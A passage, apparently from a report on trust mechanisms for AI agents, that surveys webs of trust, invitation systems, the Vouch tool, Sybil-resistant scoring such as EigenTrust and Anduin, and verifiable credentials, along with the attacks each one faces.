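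Requiring three signatures helps if the signers make their mistakes independently. If each lets a false key through one time in ten, all three will let it through one time in a thousand. But if all three copied the fingerprint from the same faulty list, the extra signatures add nothing. Long chains are weaker than short ones. If each signature has a 90% chance of being sound, all the signatures in a five-step chain are sound only 59% of the time.

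The rule also blocks a simple Sybil attack. Ulrich, Holz and colleagues (2011) point out in *Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* that a deceiver who signs a false key with many invented identities gains nothing, because Ana has not marked any of them as trusted. For this protection, PGP users have to judge each signer by hand.

### Why PGP's network stayed small

Few people made that effort. Ulrich and colleagues analysed a December 2009 copy of the public servers where people look up PGP keys. Of 2.7 million keys, only 325,410 were valid and had given or received a valid signature. About 45,000 of these formed a core in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other.

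Even in the core, the classic rule was hard to satisfy. Most keys carried only one or two signatures from other core members, so three marginally trusted signers could not validate them. The best-connected key could reach about 40,100 others within five steps, but only if its owner fully trusted everyone along the way. Many people collected signatures without giving any. The German publisher Heise had signed 23,813 keys, but only 2,578 of them belonged to the core.

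GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* calls the obstacles social rather than technical. A user's correspondents have to adopt the software too, and enough of them have to meet and sign one another's keys. Many did this at "key-signing parties", whose value was disputed. Jon Masters dismissed the parties as mostly a show in *kernel.org status* (2011), a discussion among developers of the Linux operating system. Another participant described people who checked a fingerprint, downloaded the key later and signed it without checking again. Frank Eigler added that a signature does not show how rigorously the signer investigated, so identity is reliable only one step away.

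In June 2019 an attack made the network even harder to use. The key servers' designers had feared that governments would force operators to replace people's keys, so they built the servers never to delete anything. Anyone could attach a signature to anyone else's key without the owner's consent. Hansen writes in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack* that unknown attackers attached nearly 150,000 signatures to his key, and GnuPG slowed to a halt when it tried to process the key. The other victim, Daniel Kahn Gillmor, reported in *OpenPGP Certificate Flooding* that his key had received about 55,000 bogus signatures. Checking his signature on a piece of software took 145 seconds of computing time instead of less than one.

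These signatures could do harm without deceiving anyone. GnuPG responded by releasing a version that ignored other people's signatures on keys from the servers unless the user changed a setting. That stopped the flood but also removed the main public source of vouches. An Arch Linux bug report, *2.2.17 release is broken by design and breaks pacman*, complained that Arch users' computers relied on those signatures to recognise new members of the packaging team.

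A public registry of AI agents can be flooded in a similar way if strangers can add permanent records about anyone. Fees help, but at the median fee that Xiong and colleagues found on Base, 150,000 ratings would cost only about $400. Letting the subject of a vouch choose whether to display it would stop the flooding. That rule is harmless for praise but would be a poor one for complaints.

Webs of trust survive in smaller communities with someone in charge. In late 2025, a security expert asked whether anyone still used one. Another participant named the Debian operating system, and Funk (2025), in *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG*, added the kernel at the core of Linux. Wolf and González Quiroga, in *Insights on the large-scale deployment of a curated Web-of-Trust*, explain that Debian found that an open web of trust was not enough by itself and curates its own collection of keys. According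 to *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF*, by the Linux Foundation's branch LF Decentralized Trust, kernel developers need signatures from two colleagues, and one administrator maintains all their keys by hand. LF Decentralized Trust doubts that many smaller projects could justify that labour. It also notes that the network works only if the public can see who has signed whose key, which some developers would rather keep private.

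### Communities that admit by invitation

Some online communities use a simpler structure, in which each member joins through an invitation from one existing member. The discussion site Lobsters publishes its tree of who invited whom, as *Why Lobste.rs Is Better Than Hacker News* describes. If twenty spammers appear, moderators can look for a common inviter, stop that person from inviting others and examine the rest of the branch. In a web of trust, several members might have vouched for each spammer, and nobody could tell which of them let the spammer in.

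Some inviters seem to be more careful when invitations can be traced back to them. A user of the discussion site Tildes writes in *A building block for the trust system* that members who persistently invite troublemakers can lose the right to invite, or even be banned, and that this made the user cautious about whom to invite. One member's account doesn't show how common such caution is, or whether the invited members behaved better as a result.

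Inviters also need to know how their invitees behave after joining. In March 2026 a Lobsters user asked for a page listing invitees' latest posts, because members could not easily tell whether they were inviting well. The request, *Comments of people you've invited* (2026), suggests that even on a site with a public invitation tree, inviters may struggle to get the information they need to choose better.

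### Vouching returns to open-source software

Open-source projects let strangers propose changes to their code, which volunteers called maintainers review. Writing a plausible change used to take enough effort to discourage most unqualified people. Language models removed much of that effort, and *Vouch* (Willison, 2026) describes a flood of worthless machine-written proposals.

In February 2026, Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026). A project using it keeps a text file of the accounts it has vouched for and those it has "denounced". When someone proposes a change, the tool looks up their account and can automatically close the proposal if the account is not on the approved list. A maintainer can add a person by writing "vouch" in a discussion. Projects can also import one another's lists, so that a person one project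 has approved can contribute to others.

Hashimoto lets each project decide its own grounds for vouching. This makes the tool easy to adopt, but an entry's meaning becomes unclear once another project imports it. One project may vouch for people who have submitted good code, while another vouches for anyone who introduces themselves politely. A person who corrected spelling in a manual could then arrive at a payments project with the same approval as a security expert. Projects can import denunciations too, so a maintainer's mistake or grudge could count against a contributor in projects where nobody knows what happened.

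An independent developer, rosslazer, has already combined the lists. *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* describes a program that collects the public files and scores each user, giving more weight to projects with more "stars", GitHub's public bookmarks. The next step was to let projects use these scores to approve contributors automatically. If those projects then added the approved users to their own files, the index would count approvals based on its own scores as new evidence.

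Vouch had 3,024 stars by 16 February, less than two weeks after its creation. Stars show interest rather than use, and the documentation at that time listed only Ghostty as a user, described the system as experimental and included no figures on its effect. A fair test would count both the worthless proposals it kept out and the good first-time contributors who gave up.

One objection to Vouch is that it shuts out newcomers. People have traditionally earned maintainers' trust by contributing, which they can't do if a project demands a vouch before the first contribution. Someone who already knows a maintainer has an advantage unrelated to their code. Projects can soften the rule by letting newcomers introduce themselves in a discussion, but a language model can write a good introduction as easily as a plausible change.

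The tool also has a milder setting that admits everyone except denounced users. Newcomers can join more easily, but a denounced user can return under a new account, which is known as whitewashing. Under the strict setting, a new account doesn't help because it has no vouch either. Friedman and Resnick found the same trade-off between stopping whitewashing and welcoming newcomers.

### A vouching protocol for AI agents

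AI agents can vouch for one another in much the same way. *How AI Agents Build Trust* promotes one system for this, the Agent Identity Protocol (AIP). Its author, The Nexus Guard, describes itself as an autonomous AI agent that helped build AIP. An agent generates a pair of keys and registers by proving that it holds the private one. It can then sign a public vouch for another agent, and later revoke it. Before dealing with a stranger, an agent can look up who vouches for the stranger, how many independent vouches the stranger has, and whether a chain of vouches connects the two.

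The article gives the example of an agent that claims it can handle someone's financial data. An AIP vouch for that agent would record only that another agent trusts it, not whether the voucher has checked its identity, honesty or skill with accounts. The article also doesn't explain how AIP would determine whether vouches are independent. An operator could register ten agents and have them all vouch for one another, giving each nine vouches.

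The article says that a world of AI agents will need Sybil resistance and a loss of reputation for people or agents who vouch carelessly, but it doesn't describe a mechanism for either. It reports 11 registered agents and no transactions in which a vouch affected a decision. That is evidence that the software existed and had a few users, but not that vouching helped anyone avoid a bad deal.

### Earning a genuine vouch in order to abuse it

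All these systems have trouble with a deceiver who behaves well for long enough. XZ Utils is a set of file-compression tools included in most Linux systems. In March 2024 a developer investigating slow logins found a backdoor hidden in it, which could have given an attacker control of a great many computers. LF Decentralized Trust reports that a developer with a fake identity, most likely working for a state, had spent two years becoming a maintainer.

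Colleagues who vouched for such a person would not have been careless in the usual sense, since they would have been reporting the useful work they had seen. The evidence misled them because the attacker had chosen what they saw. More vouches would hardly have helped, since all of them would have rested on the same two years of good conduct. Affinidi, a company working on a replacement for the kernel's web of trust, observes that such an attacker only has to become someone the community trusts.

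Still, two years of work is expensive. If a skilled programmer costs $200,000 a year, the attack cost $400,000. That would deter a thief hoping to take $50,000 from an auditor's clients, but not a government that wants access to servers around the world. Language models may lower this cost. An operator could have AI agents make useful contributions to hundreds of projects at once under different names, and wait for any of the projects to offer one a position of trust.

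The proposed replacement for the kernel's system would let developers prove that they are real people with real relationships to other developers, without publishing the whole network. In *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood*, a talk for a kernel developers' conference in October 2026, Reed, Gore and Montgomery (2026) cite XZ Utils as a reason for concern about contributors' identities. Such proofs would make invented developers harder to create. But a government can assign a real employee to do what an invented developer would, and proving that the employee is a person doesn't show that they have good intentions.

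Relationships are also easy to collect. LF Decentralized Trust reports that at an event in early 2026, 200 people used a phone app to form more than 650 new connections in one day, or about six or seven each. Such a connection is accurate as a record that two people met, but a project that treated it as a vouch for honesty would be relying on the judgement of people who had known each other for a few minutes.

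### Traded, stolen and outdated vouches

People may vouch for someone as a favour, or in return for a vouch. In the PGP core, about half of all signatures were reciprocated. This is innocent when the signatures concern identity, because two people who meet can check each other's keys. But if two auditors vouch for each other's competence, the buyer should ask whether either would have done so without the promise of a vouch in return. Cryptographic checks can't show this.

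Someone who steals a voucher's private key can vouch for accomplices in the voucher's name. The voucher can revoke the key after discovering the theft, but this protects only people who learn of the revocation. An attack can also stop that news from reaching them. After the 2019 attack, GnuPG could no longer import Gillmor's key from the servers in the usual way, so users might have missed a notice that he had revoked it.

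Vouches also go out of date without any theft. A person who vouched for an auditor two years ago may not know that it has since changed owners or switched to a cheaper model. Expiry dates limit this damage if vouchers check again before renewing. But someone who vouches for 50 agents and renews each one every three months has to make 200 checks a year, and will be tempted to skip most of them.

Vouching networks can also shut out capable outsiders, because members may vouch only for people they already know. In the 2009 data, many keys belonged to small groups that had no signatures linking them to the core in both directions, although a single mutual signature would have joined a group to it. From outside, an honest circle of friends can look just like one operator's fake agents.

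### Should vouchers share the penalty?

People who vouch carelessly face no penalty unless someone holds them to account. One proposal on Tildes, *brainstorming trust system ideas*, would lower members' reputations when the people they invited behave badly, so that nobody could hand out invitations in bulk without consequences. It would also demote everyone a banned member had invited, so an innocent invitee could suffer for the inviter's conduct.

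A penalty that stops corrupt vouchers without silencing honest ones is hard to find. Suppose a cheat offers $1,000 for a vouch, and the community discovers half of all betrayals. The penalty must exceed $2,000 to deter a member from taking the bribe. An honest member, meanwhile, might gain about $5 worth of goodwill by vouching for a newcomer. If the newcomer has a probability *q* of being a cheat, the member expects to lose *q* × ½ × $2,000, or $1,000*q*. Vouching is worthwhile only if *q* is below 0.5%, and hardly anyone can be that sure of a stranger.

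Competent newcomers without friends in the community lose the most from this. In the discussion *ActivityPub spam, onboarding*, one user suggested banning anyone who invites a spammer. Another replied that this would make a system fail or restrict it to a very small group, would harm vulnerable people most, and might not even stop bad actors. The second user gave no data, but the arithmetic supports the concern about the group's size.

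Rewards can offset some of the fear. If the member in the example also received $20 whenever a newcomer did well, vouching would be worthwhile as long as *q* stayed below about 2.5%. But an operator could then create harmless agents and vouch for them to collect the money. Tildes reportedly punishes only members who repeatedly invite troublemakers, which spares those who make an honest mistake but also a corrupt member who sells a single valuable vouch.

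Shared penalties may even lead people to hide misconduct. An inviter is often the first to notice that an invitee has started to cheat, but has a reason to keep quiet if both will be punished. A community could waive the penalty for inviters who withdraw their vouch and report the problem before anyone else does.

The Tildes proposal would also make vouching less risky by letting members see some of a newcomer's work first. Newcomers without an invitation could join immediately but make only one post and five comments a day until an established member vouched for them. An open-source project could similarly let unknown contributors submit one small change at a time. Maintainers would still have to review those changes, though, and an operator with a hundred accounts could submit a hundred at once.

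## Can the links between participants expose fake identities?

An operator can open a hundred accounts and have them vouch for one another, but it cannot make outsiders vouch for them. A buyer who only counts vouches won't see this, but someone who can see the whole network may notice that nobody outside the hundred deals with them. Several methods use this pattern without needing to know who anyone is. They treat a rating, vouch, friendship or payment as a link between two participants, and calculate how much trust can reach a stranger along the links.

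### EigenTrust: weighting raters by their own scores

On early file-sharing networks, people downloaded music and programs from strangers' computers, and some of the files were decoys or viruses. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, proposed a score that gives more weight to raters who have high scores themselves. This definition is circular, so the calculation starts with a guess and improves it:

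1. Each participant subtracts its bad experiences with every other participant from its good ones. Negative totals become zero.
2. It divides each total by the sum of all its totals, so that its ratings add up to 1. A cheat who reports a million good downloads from one accomplice then has no more influence than one who reports ten.
3. All participants pass their trust on to the others in proportion to these ratings.
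4. In each round, a fixed share *a* of all trust goes to a few "pre-trusted" participants instead, such as the network's founders.
5. The last two steps repeat until the scores settle.

If *c*ᵢⱼ is participant *i*'s rating of *j* after the division, and *p*ⱼ is *j*'s share of the pre-trust, the new score of *j* in each round is

(1 − *a*)(*c*₁ⱼ*t*₁ + *c*₂ⱼ*t*₂ + …) + *ap*ⱼ

where *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the scores from the round before.

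Suppose Ida, Joel and Kit are auditors who sometimes hire one another, and Lux is a false account that Kit controls. Ida is the only pre-trusted participant. She has had eight good jobs from Joel and two from Kit, so she rates Joel 0.8 and Kit 0.2. Joel has rated only Ida, while Kit and Lux have rated only each other. With *a* at 0.2, the scores change as follows.

| | Ida | Joel | Kit | Lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|
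| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 1 | 20% | 64% | 16% | 0% |
| Round 2 | 71% | 13% | 3% | 13% |
| Round 3 | 30% | 46% | 22% | 3% |
| Settled | 41% | 26% | 18% | 15% |

The settled score is also the share of time that a wanderer would spend with each participant if it followed the ratings at random and jumped back to Ida one step in five on average. Without those jumps, the wanderer would eventually follow Ida's link to Kit and then stay with Kit and Lux forever. The pair would hold 89% of all trust after 20 rounds, and nearly all of it in the end. If Ida had never rated Kit, both would score zero, however many false accounts they added.

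The anchor reduces Kit's gain from inventing Lux but does not eliminate it. If Kit had no false account and rated only Ida, Kit's score would be 9%. Inventing Lux doubles that to 18% and gives Kit a second account with a score of 15%.

In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust greatly reduced bad downloads even when up to 70% of participants conspired to praise one another. This result depends on the pre-trusted participants being honest. They suggest choosing very few pre-trusted participants and warn against including even one conspirator. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) reports experiments on a similar score in which this defence became completely ineffective once the attacker was one of the pre-trusted participants.

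The scores are also relative, so Joel's 26% isn't his chance of doing a good job, and a company that needs a 90% chance of a sound audit cannot tell from it whether he is good enough. A rating of zero may mean that the rater had bad experiences or none at all. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts EigenTrust for AI agents by scoring each topic separately, but tests this only in simulations.

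### Copying the whole network

Lux exposes a weakness in EigenTrust, but symmetric scores have a more basic one. Traupman defines a score as symmetric if it stays the same when the participants swap labels. Such a score depends only on the pattern of links and gives nobody a special position. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric score can resist Sybil attacks, except trivial ones that rank everybody equally.

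The proof relies on copying the network. Suppose Joel has the highest score and Kit the lowest. Kit opens one false account for every participant and reproduces all the original ratings among these accounts. The network now consists of two identical halves. Swapping their labels changes nothing, so a symmetric score must give Joel and his copy the same score. Kit owns the copy and has therefore moved from last place to a tie for first. Copying a whole network would be cheap on a registry such as ERC-8004, where posting a rating can cost a fraction of a cent.

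The proof fails if the score treats someone as special. EigenTrust does this by pre-trusting Ida. A copy of Ida is not pre-trusted, so a copied network with no links from the real one would score zero. Lux shows that this is not always enough. But Cheng and Friedman also found some asymmetric scores that resist Sybil attacks, as Prost (2026) notes in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*.

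The buyer is a natural choice for the special participant, because it at least knows that its own account is genuine. *Sustainable Cooperation in Peer-To-Peer Networks* (2023) describes personalised scores of this kind, which are positive only if a path of links leads from the viewer to the stranger. Kit can copy the buyer's account and all its links, but the buyer will still trace links from the original account.

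One personalised score is the maximum flow. It treats each link as a pipe whose width is the amount of trust it can carry. The stranger's score is the most that can flow to it from the buyer through all the pipes together. If the buyer trusts Ida up to 10 units, Ida trusts Kit up to 3, and Kit claims to trust Lux up to 1,000, no more than 3 units can reach Lux. Kit's own score also stays at 3, however many accounts Kit adds. This limits the score of each fake account but not the number of fakes, so Kit could still create a hundred accounts that each score 3 and fill the buyer's list with them.

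*Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* (Hopcroft and Sheldon, 2008) proposes a small change to random-walk scores such as EigenTrust. A participant's score becomes the chance that the wanderer reaches them before it jumps back, regardless of how often it returns to them. In the example, Kit scores 33% with or without Lux, because nothing that happens after the wanderer reaches Kit can affect the score.

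Kit can still hurt others by changing links. Linking to Lux instead of Ida lowers Joel's score from 73% to 64%, because the wanderer no longer gets from Kit to Joel. However, Hopcroft and Sheldon prove that participants cannot overtake anyone with at least twice their score just by changing their own links. False accounts give participants more power to overtake others only if the wanderer sometimes jumps to those accounts, so they give no extra power in a system where every jump leads to a trusted participant. Cheng and Friedman's standard rules out any improvement in rank. Hopcroft and Sheldon consider that very strong and settle for limiting the damage.

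### Few links from honest accounts to fake ones

A different group of methods tries to identify the fake accounts themselves. The best known are SybilGuard (2006), SybilLimit (2008) and SybilRank (2012), all designed with social networks in mind. As Prost explains, SybilGuard and SybilRank assume that honest accounts form a well-connected network with only a few links to the fakes. SybilLimit relies on the same idea. An attacker can create any number of accounts and links among them, but has to persuade a real person to accept each link to an honest account.

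Suppose 1,000 honest accounts have ten links each to other honest accounts, and an attacker with 10,000 fakes has persuaded honest users to accept five links. A random walk among the honest accounts has about a 0.05% chance of crossing to the fakes at each step, or about 0.5% over ten steps. Adding another million fakes would not change these odds. But if the attacker obtained 500 links instead of five, the chance of crossing within ten steps would rise to about 39%.

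SybilGuard traces long random routes along the links between accounts. Each account has a fixed rule that matches every incoming link to an outgoing one, so routes that arrive through the same link stay together afterwards. An account accepts a stranger if their routes cross. Two honest accounts' routes are likely to cross, but the fakes' routes can enter the honest network only through the few links into it, so they share the same paths and the limited number of places along them. In a network of a million users, SybilGuard admits about 2,000 fakes for each of these links. SybilLimit uses many shorter routes and compares their final links, which reduces the number to between 10 and 30.

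SybilRank is designed for a company that can see its whole network. The company gives trust to some accounts it has checked by hand, then lets that trust spread along links for a few rounds, stopping before much of it reaches the fakes. It then divides each account's trust by the number of links the account has, so that users don't rank higher just for being popular, and sends the lowest-ranked accounts to its staff for inspection.

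This worked well at Tuenti, a Spanish social network. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked as most likely to be fake deserved suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts that staff inspected after users reported them. SybilRank can therefore save inspectors a lot of work, but the test didn't measure how many better-connected fakes escaped inspection because they were ranked as more likely to be real.

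### Fakes that make real friends

Other tests on social networks contradicted the assumptions. In 2011, researchers examined about 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, then a large Chinese social network. The fakes had mixed into the network much as ordinary users do instead of forming tight clusters, and most of the links between them had arisen by accident. A method that looks for a cluster of fakes connected to the rest of the network by only a few links would not find one there.

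Honest users can also be careless about whom they accept. In another 2011 experiment, researchers ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. About 19% of strangers accepted their friend requests. When the accounts then approached friends of those people, 59% accepted. The first links made later ones easier to get, but the methods assume that fake accounts will continue to have few links to honest users.

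An attacker can also choose where to connect. Prost cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues in which attacks at the edge of a network defeat methods that look for a narrow bridge between two regions. If such a method rejects everyone beyond a narrow bridge, it will also reject honest people in small, poorly connected groups like those in the PGP network. If it accepts everyone there, it will let in fakes.

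These results depend on how much effort, risk or money it takes to form a link. Accepting a friend request takes one click and rarely has any immediate consequence for the person who accepts. Payments to honest sellers may be harder to fake in large numbers because each one costs money.

### Anduin: following payments between AI agents

Ramji and colleagues built a system called Anduin on this idea. They did the work at Circle, which issues USDC, the digital dollar used in most x402 payments, so their employer has an interest in the growth of such payments. They collected data on 66.1 million x402 payments across 16 blockchains, in which 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers a total of $6.1 million.

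Anduin scores providers using payments, without ratings. It starts with the providers a buyer has already paid, finds their other customers, and scores the other providers those customers have paid. For example, if a company's agent buys data from a service, and other customers of that service have paid an auditor, the auditor gets a score. It gets no score if its only connections are payments among strangers who have no such link to the buyer.

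Ramji and colleagues use a hypothetical example to compare three rules for scoring the auditor. Suppose the company has paid the data service $4. A second customer has paid the service and the auditor $8 each, and a third customer has paid them $1 each.

| Rule | How the company's $4 limits the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum flow | Both other customers share one limit of $4 | 4 |
| Sum | Each has its own limit of $4, so they contribute $4 and $1 | 5 |
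| Amplified flow | The limit is $4 for each of the two, and they can pool the resulting $8 | 8 |

Under maximum flow, no auditor can score more than the company's total past spending. This limit is safe but uninformative, because many candidates reach it. In the evaluation, 78% of buyers had ties between candidates. The other two rules give more credit when several customers have chosen the same auditor.

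The security proof concerns a cheat who sets up a false auditor with no real customers. Every path from the company to this auditor must pass through an account that the cheat controls and that has paid one of the company's known providers. If the cheat's accounts have paid those providers *m* dollars in total, at most *m* can flow through them, so the auditor's score cannot exceed *m* under any of the three rules. The cheat cannot raise this limit by splitting *m* among a thousand accounts, or by paying the auditor any amount from its own accounts, which costs only the transaction fees.

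### Accuracy and the price of an attack

To test the scores, Ramji and colleagues calculated them from the payments in the 90 days before 21 June 2026, then checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. Buyers had an average of 381 candidates, so a random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time. The researchers also calculated the minimum an attacker would have to spend to put a false provider at the top of every buyer's list, or among the first 25.

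| Rule | Buyers whose next new provider ranked first | Cost of first place for all buyers | Cost of a place in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of customers in the whole market | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by fellow customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

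Counting fellow customers is a form of collaborative filtering, the method behind many shopping sites' recommendations. It is as accurate as amplified flow but about 23 times cheaper to manipulate, because an account that pays a known provider a fraction of a cent counts as much as a major customer. Adding up fellow customers' spending is even worse, because an attacker can become a fellow customer with one tiny payment to a known provider and then send a large sum to itself.

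In their summary, Ramji and colleagues report an accuracy of 23.6% for amplified flow, slightly above collaborative filtering's. That figure comes from a version of the score that reduces the influence of large payments, while the $8,259 comes from a version based on dollars and fees, which was 22.8% accurate. Both versions differ from collaborative filtering by only about three buyers, so the reason to prefer amplified flow is its resistance to attack.

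Counting the days on which a buyer returned to a provider, instead of the dollars it spent, raised accuracy to 25.5%. An attacker would then have to wait as well as pay. Ramji and colleagues left this version out of their main attack calculations because they could not assign a dollar cost to the delay.

The $8,259 is 20% of what the buyers in the test had spent, but only about $10 per buyer. An attacker can capture many buyers with the same money, because paying a popular provider can raise the false auditor's score for all of that provider's customers. The proof also treats this money as lost, although the attacker receives whatever service it paid for. An attacker that needs data or computing anyway could raise a false auditor's score at little extra cost.

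### What a payment doesn't show

Anduin predicts which provider a buyer will pay next, and the buyer may choose badly. Payment records don't show whether the buyer was satisfied. A client who paid for a worthless audit and never returned looks the same as a satisfied client who needed only one. This matters because 51.1% of the buyer–provider pairs had only one payment.

The accuracy figures also come from a small and unusual group. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 made another payment in the 30 days after the cutoff, and only 813 of those paid an established provider that was new to them. "Established" means having at least two customers, so the test excluded new providers with fewer. One buyer accounted for 31% of the group's spending, and the top 79 accounted for 91%. The results are weak evidence of how well Anduin would serve the other 99.4% of buyers, and Anduin cannot help a buyer that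 has never paid anyone.

The proof assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. If the attacker owned the data service, payments to it from the attacker's other accounts would cost only fees, and the company's $4 payment to the service would connect the company to the false auditor. An honest-looking service could also sell this connection by secretly refunding the attacker's payments. EigenTrust has the same weakness if one of its pre-trusted participants is a conspirator, but a network's designers can choose those few participants carefully. A buyer's known providers are whichever sellers it happened to pay, often only a cent or so.

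The proof also does not cover an auditor with real customers. It assumes that honest buyers pay only for genuine service, so an auditor that works well for months and then starts to cheat keeps all the trust it has earned. Payments from its first victims may even raise its score among their fellow customers. Late cheating defeats ordinary reputation scores too, and in this system victims cannot leave a bad rating.

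The cost of an attack also depends on what buyers have spent in the past rather than on the amount they are about to risk. The largest buyer in the test had spent $12,612 in 90 days, and an attacker could put a false provider at the top of that buyer's list for $291. The same attack would cost $1.86 under collaborative filtering. A cost of $291 is probably enough to protect a ten-cent purchase, but it would not discourage an auditor who hoped to find a flaw worth $50,000.

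## What does a verifiable credential prove about an agent?

A new auditor that nobody has paid yet, however good, scores zero in a system that follows payments. It may still have passed a licensing body's test, and a signed statement from that body could show buyers that it did. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) defines a common format for such statements. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, endorsed it in May 2025.

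In the standard's terms, the issuer signs a credential, the subject is the party it describes, and the holder keeps it. An auditor is usually both subject and holder. The company's agent is the relying party, which the standard calls the verifier.

### From the issuer to the buyer

Suppose the auditor has two credentials to show the company.

| | Licence | Grant of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | A licensing body for code auditors | The security firm that operates the auditor |
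| Statement | The auditor passed the test for payment software | The auditor may receive confidential code and sign contracts worth up to $500 |
| Valid for | One year | One day |

Both credentials refer to the auditor by an identifier. This can be a decentralised identifier (DID), a string of characters that leads to a public document listing the auditor's public keys. To replace a key, the auditor updates the document and keeps the same identifier, so its credentials still work. But DIDs can be as easy to create as keys, so they don't stop an operator from having a hundred of them.

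The credentials reach the company in six steps:

1. **Issuance.** The licensing body tests the auditor, writes the result and the auditor's identifier into a credential, and signs it. The security firm signs the grant of authority in the same way.
2. **Holding.** The auditor keeps both credentials in a digital wallet, along with its own private key.
3. **Request.** The company's agent asks for the credentials and sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
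4. **Presentation.** The auditor's software combines the credentials, the challenge and the company's name into one file and signs it.
5. **Checking.** The company's agent checks all the signatures and the challenge. It also checks that neither credential has expired and that neither issuer has revoked one.
6. **Decision.** The company's agent decides whether it trusts these issuers enough for this job.

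The challenge is needed because anyone who has seen a credential can copy the file. A dishonest former client could send the auditor's licence to the company, but could not sign the new challenge without the auditor's private key. The company's name protects against a cheat who poses as a customer, passes the company's challenge to the real auditor, and forwards the signed reply. The company's agent would reject that reply because it would name the cheat as the intended recipient. Sporny and colleagues warn that the data model does not prevent such attacks by itself, so developers have to add these protections.

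An issuer can revoke credentials by publishing a list in the format of W3C's *Bitstring Status List v1.0*. Each credential has one bit in the list, which is 1 if the issuer has revoked the credential and 0 otherwise. A list for 100,000 credentials is only 12.5 kilobytes, so the company's agent can download all of it without revealing to the issuer which credential it wants to check. Short validity periods also help. The firm's grant of authority expires within a day even if nobody checks the list, though the firm has to issue a new one every morning.

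Holders can also disclose only part of a credential. In one common method, the issuer signs a list of hashes, one for each statement in the credential. The auditor reveals only the statement about payment software, and the company's agent checks that this statement's hash is on the signed list. The issuer adds random characters to each statement before hashing it, so nobody can work out the hidden statements by hashing guesses.

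This can go wrong if the issuer splits up statements that belong together. Suppose the firm lets the auditor sign contracts for proofreading and answer questions about payment audits. If the firm certifies "may sign contracts", "proofreading", "may answer questions" and "payment audits" separately, the auditor can show only the first and last and appear to have permission to sign contracts for payment audits. Sporny and colleagues describe the same problem with a university that certifies a person's roles and departments separately. Holders can also leave out unfavourable credentials.

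### What a successful check establishes

If all the signatures are valid and the challenge matches, the company knows three things:

- Someone with the issuer's private key signed the credential.
- Nobody has altered the credential since.
- Whoever answered the challenge was able to use the auditor's private key at that moment.

If the issuer publishes a status list, the company also knows that the issuer had not revoked the credential when it last updated the list.

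Sporny and colleagues say explicitly that none of this shows the issuer was right. Suppose again that 30 of every 100 auditors are competent, and that 90% of the competent ones and 5% of the rest pass the licensing test. A licensed auditor then has an 89% chance of being competent, just short of what the company needs. If someone leaks the answers and half of the incompetent auditors pass, the chance falls to 44%, even though the signatures are still valid.

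The statement may also no longer be true, for instance because the operator has replaced the model since the auditor tested it. A licence that certifies skill is weak evidence of honesty. Someone who has stolen the agent's key could also answer the challenge correctly.

Anyone can issue a credential. The auditor could create a second identifier, call it the International Board of Code Auditors, and use it to license itself. Every signature would be valid, so the company's agent needs its own list of issuers it trusts for each kind of claim.

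Credentials are better suited to proving authority than ability. The firm may be wrong about how skilled its auditor is, but it decides what the auditor may do, so its signed grant proves the auditor's authority. The company still has to check that the signing key belongs to the firm and that the firm has not withdrawn the grant. If the auditor passes part of its authority to a subcontractor, the company must check each grant in the chain and make sure that none exceeds the one before. For example, an auditor that may sign contracts for up to $500 cannot authorise another agent to sign one for $1,000.

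### Genuine certificates that misled people

Websites have relied on a similar system for decades. Companies called certificate authorities sign certificates that link a website's name to its public key, and browsers come with a list of trusted authorities. In 2011, intruders broke into a Dutch certificate authority called DigiNotar and issued themselves hundreds of certificates, including one for Google's websites. Someone used that certificate to intercept the connections of Gmail users in Iran. Browsers accepted it because it carried DigiNotar's real signature. When browser makers found out, they stopped trusting DigiNotar, which also invalidated the certificates of its honest customers.

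An accurate certificate can also mislead people. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the same name as a well-known payments company registered in Delaware. A certificate authority confirmed that Carroll's company existed and issued a certificate with its name, which some browsers displayed next to or instead of the web address. The registration and certificate cost about $177. A dishonest auditor could make itself look like a famous security firm in the same way, without forging anything.

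Issuers sometimes change what a credential means. Twitter used to give a blue badge to well-known accounts after checking who ran them. In November 2022, it began selling the badge for $8 a month without that check. An account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly bought one and announced that insulin was now free. The badge now showed only that someone had paid, but many readers still took it as proof of identity.

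### When a language model runs the procedure

Checking credentials takes several steps in a fixed order, and an AI agent may have to complete them unsupervised. Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, using a system with two separate domains, each representing an organisation and containing two agents. Every agent had a DID on a public test ledger run by the province of British Columbia.

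A new agent began with a basic credential that showed little more than that it was an agent in its domain. It then exchanged credentials with the domain's issuing agent, which gave it a richer credential with details such as its role, abilities or authority. Agents from the two domains used these richer credentials to identify themselves to each other.

Ordinary software made and checked the signatures, but the language models ran the rest of the procedure. They had written instructions for the steps, and they decided when to call each tool and what to send. The researchers chose this design partly because language models can read credentials written in plain language, so organisations would not have to agree on a fixed format first.

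They tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, running the procedure 100 times per model within each domain and 10 times per model between domains. GPT-4.1 succeeded in nearly every run between domains and within one domain, but it usually failed within the other, even though the instructions were almost the same. One reason was that the two domains connected the models to their tools differently.

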